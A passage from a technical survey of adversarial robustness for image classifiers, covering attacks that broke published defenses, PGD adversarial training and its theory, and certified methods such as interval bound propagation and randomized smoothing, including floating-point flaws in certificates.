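The paper's own results contained the second warning sign. When the designers tested their network on adversarial examples made on a standard adversarially trained network, its accuracy fell to 67%. The attacker had no access to their network and made no allowance for the encoding, yet these examples lowered accuracy about 13 points more than the white-box attack did. The gap is reversed for Mądry and colleagues' network, which is 14 points more accurate on examples from a PGD-trained copy than against PGD run on the network itself.

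Athalye and colleagues used BPDA. On the backward pass, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises with the pixel value, so that a gradient could pass through. They ran this attack on two versions of the defense:

| CIFAR-10, budget 0.031 | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

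The encoding alone gave no measurable protection, since the new attack cut accuracy to 1% even at half the perturbation budget. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training keeps without any encoding. The encoding had therefore raised the reported accuracy by about 30 points while lowering the real accuracy by about 17. Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which did not make the network robust to stronger ones.

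PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues (2018), was less harmful but no more effective. Like the detector that Uesato and colleagues defeated, it uses PixelCNN and relies on the theory that adversarial examples look improbable. PixelDefend therefore searches for the most probable image within the budget around the input, building it pixel by pixel, and classifies that image instead. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier at a budget of 0.031. They thought nobody could attack the whole system end to end, because differentiating through the pixel-by-pixel procedure takes a lot of computation and the gradients vanish.

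BPDA makes that differentiation unnecessary. Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend in the forward pass and skipped it in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. They rebuilt the defense with a newer version of PixelCNN, so the system they attacked was not exactly the original. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

Before the new attacks, the published numbers for PixelDefend (46%) and adversarial training (47%) would have looked equally good. PixelDefend, which puts a cleaning step in front of an ordinary classifier, seemed to offer the same protection without training against PGD.

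### Clear gradients are not robustness

This explanation is insufficient because undefended networks also have usable gradients, yet they have almost no robustness. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network falls from 95.2% to 3.5% under twenty steps of PGD. On ImageNet, the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' undefended network falls from 76.13% to 0.04% at a budget of 4, while their adversarially trained network keeps 33.58%. Undefended networks pass most of the warning-sign tests because attacks on them work so well.

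In Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment, PGD's final losses clustered tightly on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it searched both about equally reliably. But the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. Good gradients let an attacker find the worst permitted image, or something close to it, but they don't determine how high the loss on that image is.

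The undefended network does worse than the PGD-trained one on the second sign. A twenty-step attack using its own gradients leaves it 3.5% accurate, while examples made on another undefended copy in only seven steps reduce its accuracy to 0.0%. The likely reason is the rounding problem that AutoAttack's second loss is designed to avoid, since ordinary networks are often extremely confident. If so, the less robust network also has slightly worse gradients, but repairing them would remove the last few points of its measured accuracy without making it safer.

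A less well-known defense from the same conference shows that a network can have clear gradients and still not be very robust. In cascade adversarial training, Na and colleagues (2018) trained one network, made adversarial examples on it with an iterative attack, and then trained a second network on those examples together with one-step examples made on the second network itself. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the defense's published accuracy either, because Na and colleagues had already tested it with a strong iterative attack. That accuracy was about 16% at a budget of 0.015, while Mądry and colleagues' method keeps more than 70% at the same budget.

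Clear gradients therefore explain why the reported accuracy of adversarial training moved by only a few points after publication. They don't explain why it started at 47% rather than near zero. Hidden gradients also don't explain every defense that failed. Athalye and colleagues list among their seven a detector by Ma and colleagues (2018) that flags adversarial examples by measuring how far an input lies from its neighbours. They defeated it without a method for recovering gradients. They ignored the detector, searched for images that the underlying classifier would misclassify with high confidence, and found that the detector missed them.

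Defenders also need gradients, so gradients affect how robust a network can become. Adversarial training needs a strong attack on every batch, and that attack must take little compute. Uesato and colleagues point out that current versions of adversarial training would not work for a model without usable gradients, because gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient. In the thermometer-encoded network, for example, the encoding hid the gradient from the network's own designers too, and they trained it to 80% robustness against an attack that missed most of the adversarial examples.

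## Second explanation: training directly on the worst case

Clear gradients do not explain why the CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues resists about half of the attacks that fool an ordinary network almost every time. Mądry and colleagues attribute the difference to training the network to reduce its loss on the worst allowed version of each image.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over images x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

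$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution the images come from and 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the designer's problem of finding weights that keep this highest loss low. As Mądry and Kolter point out in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, the order matters because the attacker moves second and can tailor the attack to the weights the designer has chosen.

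A small value of this objective would guarantee robustness against every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented. If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class at most half the probability, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss in the allowed region is below ln 2, the region therefore contains no adversarial example. The objective is defined over a set of images rather than a particular attack, whereas many failed defenses were designed against the attacks known at the time. On CIFAR-10, however, the networks never came close to a small value for every image.

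Mądry and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimization applies it to problems with uncertain data, by specifying a set of values the data might take and looking for the solution that performs best under the worst of them. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, had already applied this approach to neural networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues had described their 2014 method as minimising the worst-case error. Both groups approximated the inner maximum with a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues argued that many small steps could come close to finding it.

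### A worked example with two pixels

A classifier with two inputs shows what training on the worst case changes. It has weights (2, −1) and answers "yes" when its score, 2x₁ − x₂, is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.2), the correct answer is "yes", so the margin, the amount by which the score exceeds zero, is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0.

The attacker may change each input by up to 0.3. The best attack lowers the first input to 0.3 and raises the second to 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. For any linear classifier and an input whose correct answer is "yes", the worst-case margin is

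$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Here that is 1.0 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this penalty for logistic regression, and it makes the inner problem trivial for linear models.

Adversarial training now takes a gradient step at the attacked input (0.3, 0.5). With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−m) for a margin m, a step of size 1 multiplies the input by 1/(1 + e^m) and adds the result to the weights. At a margin of 0.1 that factor is 0.475, and the weights move to about (2.14, −0.76). The attacker's best input is still (0.3, 0.5), where the margin is now about 0.26. The step also reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which the attacker exploits, from 3 to 2.90. A step at the clean input would have raised the worst-case margin only to about 0.18, because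 it would have increased that sum to 3.11.

Suppose the designer had kept the old weights and hidden the gradient. PGD would have no direction to follow, but (0.3, 0.5) would still be an allowed input with a margin of 0.1, and an attacker could find it by guessing or by copying the model. If the budget grew to 0.35, the old weights would give a worst-case margin of −0.05, which is a wrong answer, whether or not the gradient was hidden. The new weights would give about +0.12.

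After five such steps, training on the worst case has reduced the second weight to almost zero, which removes the classifier's dependence on the second input. That input is 0.2 and the attacker can move it by 0.3, far enough to change its sign, so the classifier can't rely on it.

The choice of training input matters in deep networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks for handwritten digits on random noise, with the same limit per pixel as their attack. These networks misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples when the noise moved every pixel by the full limit in a random direction, and 90.4% when the size of the changes also varied. The network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, so noise almost never resembles an attack.

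### Why researchers trust PGD with the inner problem

No formula gives the worst-case input for a deep network. The loss has many local maxima within the allowed region, so a gradient attack might stop at one far below the highest. If that happened often, adversarial training would be minimising a loss much lower than the worst case.

The restart experiment used to check for hidden gradients also addresses this worry. Around each of ten test images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, the 100,000 PGD runs ended with losses in a narrow range.

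The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and in nearly perpendicular directions from one another. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so an attacker gains little by finding a different one.

From this Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input will find a significantly higher peak than PGD. They called PGD a universal "first-order adversary", because gradients are first-order information. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists every attack of this kind. They compared this limit on attackers to cryptography's assumption that an attacker can perform only a limited amount of computation. They conceded that there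 might be isolated, much higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, tested the conjecture with a gradient attack in which each image's step also depends on the other images in its batch. A single run left the MNIST challenge network about 90.5% accurate, against 92.5% for a single run of PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it left their adversarially trained network 67.6% accurate, against 71.5%. A single PGD run can therefore overstate accuracy by about four points. Restarts close most of the gap, since the two attacks ended within a point of each other on both challenge networks when both used restarts. The conjecture holds as an approximation, but it depends heavily on what counts as "significantly".

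*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) offers a reason why PGD does so well on these networks. It measures how much the true loss differs, anywhere within the budget, from a linear prediction based on the gradient at the original image. The gap was around 10 on CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 on networks trained with four or more. Adversarial training with enough steps therefore makes the loss nearly linear around each image, and following the gradient of a linear loss leads straight to the worst case, as in the two-pixel example. With too few steps, the loss can stay sharply curved, and the inner attack can miss the worst case by a wide margin.

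*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that adversarial training flattens the loss around natural images so much that gradients become a poor guide, and that attackers should use second derivatives, which measure curvature. But a network that truly resists small changes to its input also has a flat loss, so flatness alone can't distinguish real robustness from a masked gradient. Also, ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so small gradients don't shorten its steps.

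In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of their tutorial, Mądry and Kolter plot the loss around a test digit for two small networks, one trained normally and one trained with PGD at a budget of 0.1. The normally trained network misclassified 71% of attacked digits and the PGD-trained one 2.8%, and doubling the number of attack steps barely changed the second figure. The normally trained network's loss rose steeply, while the PGD-trained network's stayed low in both the gradient direction and a random one, and would have looked completely flat on the same scale. Mądry and Kolter conclude that such networks appear genuinely robust, but add that a plot of two directions cannot rule out a steep rise in another. Gradient-free attacks found almost no additional adversarial examples on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which makes a hidden steep direction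 less likely, but only exact solvers, which work on small networks, can exclude one. *SORA* (2026) still describes PGD as widely regarded as a strong first-order adversary, and its experiments include networks trained with two and ten PGD steps.

### The network has to be large enough

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem for a given network may leave a high loss. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. A straight line may separate two classes of points, but if each point becomes a square containing all its allowed perturbations, the boundary may have to bend around the squares' corners. A small network may not be able to represent such a boundary.

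Their smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to classify ordinary digits. When they trained networks of this small size against PGD, some learned nothing and gave the same answer for every digit. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Network and training images | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
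|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ten times wider, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, making the network larger gave almost no protection against PGD. With adversarial training, the extra width added 8 points of accuracy on unaltered images but only 2 under attack. These results suggest that capacity mainly reduced how much accuracy on unaltered images the network lost in becoming robust. Width may also make the inner problem easier, since *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) reports smoother loss surfaces for wider networks on simulated data.

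The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. In the first layer, only 3 of the 32 filters were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies each pixel by a constant, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 therefore can't affect the filter's output for a pixel more than 0.3 below the threshold. Since most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white, the thresholds remove much of the effect of an attacker's changes.

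They then tried to build the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled these networks on every test image. The visible features were therefore not enough on their own, and the rest of the weights also had to adapt to the attacks. The thresholds also show that the two explanations can be hard to separate in one network. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero, even if a large enough change would push it over. This may partly explain why gradient attacks needed so many restarts on this network and why the gradient-free Square Attack did better.

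### Danskin's theorem

After the inner attack finds a bad image, the designer updates the weights as if that image were an ordinary training example. This step needs justifying because it ignores how the attacker will respond to the new weights.

The justification usually given is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Suppose that g(θ, δ) is the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and that φ(θ) is its maximum over the allowed perturbations. If the allowed set is closed and bounded, and g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ, then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is

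$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta\,g(\theta,\delta),$$

where 𝒮*(θ) is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation δ* does, then φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at δ*:

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

For a small enough step, the designer can therefore ignore the attacker's response. In the two-pixel example, the worst input was (0.3, 0.5) both before and after the update, so the step at that input was exactly a step on the worst-case loss.

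Mądry and colleagues drew a broader corollary. They claimed that the gradient at any maximizer, even one of several, gives a direction in which a step on the weights reduces the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly cover their networks, because common components such as ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, put kinks in the loss, and because PGD finds local maxima rather than the global one. They argued that the kinks fill no volume, so training will practically never land on one. To handle local maxima, they shrank the allowed set to a region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem applies within that region, so the update reduces the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, even if a worse one exists elsewhere.

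Other researchers accept the method and are blunter about the theory. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved only approximately. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem and covers networks that are not differentiable everywhere, but this version still needs at least one exact maximizer. In one of the paper's examples, using the wrong point gives a gradient of zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and Kolter advise using the strongest inner attack available, because they find that training follows the theorem's predictions more closely as the attack gets closer to the true maximum.

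### The corollary is false

The more serious objection does not depend on PGD's failings. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that even with a perfect inner attack, a step along the negative gradient may increase the worst-case loss, however small the step. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives a counterexample with a single weight w in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is wδ, so the worst-case loss is |w|.

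At w = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximizer. Suppose the inner attack returns δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so a designer following the corollary would reduce w. But at w = −0.1 the attacker switches to δ = −1 and the loss rises to 0.1. Mądry and colleagues correctly show that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient, but the last step of their proof wrongly infers that it always falls in the opposite direction. That inference holds where the function is smooth, but where several perturbations tie for the maximum, the function has a kink and can rise in both directions.

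Ties of this kind are easy to reach. The two-pixel classifier reaches one when its second weight becomes zero, because the attacker's choice of second input then no longer matters. A gradient step at (0.3, 0.5) still improves the worst-case margin there, but by less than half as much as a step that leaves the second weight alone. For deep networks, Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starts on one image end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues saw the same clustering of losses in their restart experiment and took it as evidence that PGD solves the inner problem. It also means that the theorem's assumption of a single maximizer is unlikely to describe these networks well. Exact ties are presumably rare, but when many peaks are nearly equal, a step that lowers one may leave another as the new maximum.

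Under Danskin's formula, a safe update must follow a direction that lowers the loss at all the tied maximizers at once. Latorre and colleagues used this reading to build a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). On CIFAR-10, DDi training was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster in the early stages. Latorre and colleagues limit that result to networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a layer's values during training. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and they say current theory can't explain why.

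DDi has also produced apparent robustness that later disappeared. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. The DDi-trained classifier stayed 66.7% accurate, compared with 20.1% for an ordinarily trained one. Its outputs had become so extreme that small edits barely changed its probabilities, and the attack could not detect which edits were helping. The paper then rescaled the outputs to a normal range while searching for adversarial examples and ran those examples on the unmodified classifier, whose accuracy fell to 22.9%. A text classifier trained with PGD had the same problem, and its accuracy dropped from 67.0% to 25.7%.

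The objection invalidates a proof that each update helps, but there is still evidence that the updates help in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training. The challenge network's 44% accuracy under attack was measured on the finished network, so it doesn't depend on how the designers justified the training steps.

### Maximizing the loss is not the same as causing errors

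In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) criticize the training objective. The inner attack maximizes cross-entropy, but an attacker wants a wrong answer, and a higher cross-entropy does not guarantee one. With ten classes, one perturbation might reduce the correct class to a probability of 0.12 and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, at about 0.10 each. The loss is 2.12, but the answer is still right. Another might give the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.80. The inner attack would choose the first perturbation, so the model would not be trained on the second.

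Their remedy is to have the inner attack search, for each wrong class, for the perturbation that maximizes the gap between that class's score and the correct one. The model then trains on the perturbation with the largest gap. Its weights are still chosen to minimize cross-entropy, so the attack and the training no longer optimize the same quantity, which is what the title refers to.

For the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, the mismatch seems to have made little difference to measured robustness. When they ran PGD on a loss built from the gap between class scores, the wide CIFAR-10 network was still 46.8% accurate, compared with 45.8% after twenty steps on cross-entropy. MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong class in turn as this remedy does, lowered the challenge network's accuracy only half a percentage point further than PGD with many restarts. If the choice of loss weakened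 the inner attack, it may have kept the network from becoming more robust, but it caused the evaluations to miss few adversarial examples.

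## Certified methods and the few ways they have failed

PGD can miss the worst input, so adversarial training doesn't show how high the loss can go. Certified methods calculate an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the correct class still wins at that bound, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

For a classifier F and an input x, a certificate is a radius R for which

$$\|x'-x\|\le R\;\Rightarrow\;F(x')=F(x).$$

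Certified methods have survived because of a proof that the classifier gives every image within R of x the same answer as x. The proof applies to any attack, including one that nobody has invented yet, because every attack ends by producing an image. It doesn't cover images further than R from x, and the guarantee holds only if the proof is correct and the computer carries it out correctly.

### Interval bound propagation

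One way to calculate such a limit is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts from the range of values that an attacker can give each pixel and works out, layer by layer, a range that the network's internal values cannot leave. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues built a training method on IBP in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Several of them later developed the MultiTargeted attack.

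The calculation stores each range as a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, the centre is the image and the radius is the budget ε. A layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b changes them to

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An input that can move by r, multiplied by a weight w, can move the output by at most |w|r, and the worst case adds up these movements. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the range.

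The following network has two hidden units, u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3). Its inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The correct answer is "yes", which the network gives when the score s = u − v − 0.4 is positive.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
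| u | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| v | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.3 |
| s | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

The range for s extends below zero, so IBP can't certify this input, even though no attack within the budget can succeed. When v is positive, s equals 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at least 0.1. When v is zero, s is at least 0.2. IBP's lower limit of −0.1 combines the smallest u, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the largest v, which needs x₁ = 0.7, because IBP treats the two units as independent although they share their inputs. Such errors can only widen the range, so IBP is one of the conservative methods, which may fail to certify a safe input.

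In a network with ordinary training, these errors can build up until the bound is useless. Gowal and colleagues therefore put the bound into the training loss. For each training image, they build the worst set of class scores that the ranges allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. They then train on the loss for those scores together with the loss for the ordinary ones. This favors networks on which IBP is accurate. Training is unstable if the budget starts at its full value, so they raise it slowly from zero.

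The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) had become tight enough on CIFAR-10 that, at a budget of 8/255, an exact solver with up to ten minutes per image barely improved on them. IBP left 68.44% of test images misclassified or uncertified, and the solver reduced that to 67.96%. At 2/255 the reduction was larger, from 55.88% to 49.98%. Calculating the IBP bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. With a small MNIST network, a pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

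RobustBench lists a related model trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a tighter kind of bound. Its provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. The difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images, so no future attack can lower the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.4 points. The most robust MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested had a similarly small gap.

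Networks with that certainty are much less accurate. The CROWN-IBP model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, barely more than the 44.04% that the CIFAR-10 challenge network gets right under attack. The loss was larger still on ImageNet images that Gowal and colleagues had shrunk to 64 pixels a side. At a budget of only 1/255, their network classified 15.96% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 6.13%. An adversarially trained network classified 48.48% of unaltered images correctly and 29.97% under PGD, but had no certificate.

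### Randomized smoothing

IBP has to follow the attacker's influence through every layer. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. For any base classifier f, Cohen and colleagues define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the winner of the vote over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose that f returns the winning class A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. The answer of g then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

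$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, a little more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. The designer knows only that f assigns at least 90% of the noisy copies of x to class A. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the noisy copies shift too, and the question is how few of them f could then assign to A. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, it still returns A with probability

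$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the vote. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to one half, so the certificate ends there. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for every larger shift there is an f with the same probabilities for which g changes its prediction.

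The theorem holds for any f, even one that is very large or has useless gradients. An attacker who used BPDA to get useful gradients would still find no adversarial examples within the certified radius.

The probabilities have no exact formula for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 new copies, calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and set p_B to one minus that limit. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.63. If the limit is one half or less, the method abstains. For each image, sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the method can't certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ.

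An attacker can also exploit sampling inside the certified radius by choosing a change that brings the vote close to a tie. The system will then often abstain, because it uses a limited number of samples. Cohen and colleagues point this out and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

For the vote to favour the correct class, f has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same noise. Salman and colleagues soon improved the certified radii by adding adversarial training, with examples made against the smoothed classifier. Certified and empirical defenses are therefore less separate than they look. Some of the published results are:

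| Images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 60.0% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 11.2% | 51.2% |

The ImageNet rows are from Cohen and colleagues (2019). The CIFAR-10 rows are from Voráček and Hein (2022). Their paper, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested networks that Salman and colleagues had trained. Both papers used 500 test images for these figures. Each row uses the noise level that does best at that radius, because more noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture.

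These ℓ2 radii aren't comparable with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so a smoothing certificate has to reach that radius to cover the budget. The networks in the table certify between 11% and 18% of images at that radius. The CROWN-IBP model, trained for the ℓ∞ budget, certifies 32.24%.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, while a plain prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. In March 2026, *Contract And Conquer* still listed heavy computation at inference, restrictions on network architecture and lost accuracy as the main obstacles to using certified methods. Chistyakova and Pautov, who wrote the paper, expect developers facing new AI regulations to look for alternatives.

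### When the arithmetic invalidates the proof

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after nearly every operation. Rounding can make the calculated radius slightly larger than the true one. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs for which a supposedly exact verifier wrongly reported a network as robust. They also built networks for which a conservative verifier gave wrong results.

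Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found such errors around ordinary test images. For neural networks, they moved an image in tiny steps towards another class until the predicted class changed, then had the verifier check the distance it had moved. A sound verifier should not certify that distance, because an adversarial example lies there. For linear classifiers, where a simple formula gives the exact radius, they searched neighbouring floating-point numbers just inside that radius for adversarial examples.

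| Certification method | Classifier (MNIST digits) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | Linear, for pairs of digits | up to 23.24% |
| β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier | Network with one hidden unit | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer solver | Network with 100 hidden units | 15.83% |
| Randomized smoothing | Smoothed classifier | up to 21.11% |

All of these rates should be zero, apart from the 0.1% that smoothing allows for. The violations are real, but most are very small. Jin and colleagues give an example where the error is in the 13th decimal place. In the table they also measured the perturbation's size with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can understate it. When they required the true size to be within the radius, the highest rate for the linear digit classifiers fell to 0.16%. They did not run this stricter test on neural networks. Errors this small would affect a published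 certified accuracy only through images whose true radius almost exactly equals the budget.

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not safe in general, because the error depends on the data and the model. They built a linear classifier with an adversarial example more than 0.1 inside its calculated radius, and with input values in the billions they made the error grow to about 1,000. Their repair replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain the exact value, and reports the lower end of the final interval as the radius. Their attack succeeded on about half of random linear classifiers before this change and on none after it.

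Voráček and Hein found a much larger failure in randomized smoothing. When noise is added to a number, the rounding leaves traces of the original number. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, a bright pixel of 0.824 plus noise of 0.00512 is stored as 0.829. A black pixel of 0 plus the same noise is stored as 0.00512, with its small digits intact. To check whether a stored value could have come from 0.824, a classifier can subtract 0.824 and add it back. This leaves 0.829 unchanged but turns 0.00512 into 0.005.

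They used this check as the base classifier for a single pixel. With σ = 0.5 and a pixel value of 210/255, about 0.82, all 100,000 noisy copies passed, and smoothing certified a radius of 1.26. A black pixel is 0.82 away, well inside that radius, but only 46% of its noisy copies passed, so smoothing gave it the opposite class.

Voráček and Hein then extended the trick to whole images, after merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test images at a radius of 3, yet each of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

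The proof of smoothing depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of one image and those of a nearby one, and floating-point arithmetic can almost eliminate that overlap. Voráček and Hein found pairs of nearby pixel values for which about 1% of the noisy versions of one could not have come from the other. If half of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph differ in this way, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from both images falls to about 2 in 10 million. The base classifier's votes on noisy copies of one image then give almost no information about its neighbour. With IBP and similar methods, a designer can track rounding errors through the network and allow for them, but smoothing assumes nothing about the base classifier and so sets no limit on how strongly that classifier might react to a rounding error.

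Their repair rounds noisy images to whole pixel values before the network processes them, and draws those values directly using integer arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, it takes 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when it reuses the same noise for all images. The repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6 for the single pixel, too small to reach the black one. On Salman and colleagues' networks, the certified accuracies changed by at most 0.4 points.

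That small difference suggests that ordinary networks don't exploit rounding by accident, so the earlier published accuracies were probably about right. Voráček and Hein add that the absence of a counterexample proves nothing, and they worry more about deliberate fraud. A company could combine a normal network with a component that recognises a known test set and produces false certificates on it.

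These failures break the claim because adversarial examples exist inside regions that the software had certified as safe. The theorems are still correct, and both repairs make the computation satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

### Certificates for images that an attacker has already changed

An attacker can also leave the certified region. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for changes that are large in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm but hard for a person to notice. Their Shadow Attack replaces the usual norm limit with penalties on changes that are uneven from one pixel to the next, shift the picture's overall colour, or affect red, green and blue differently. The result looks like a soft change in lighting.

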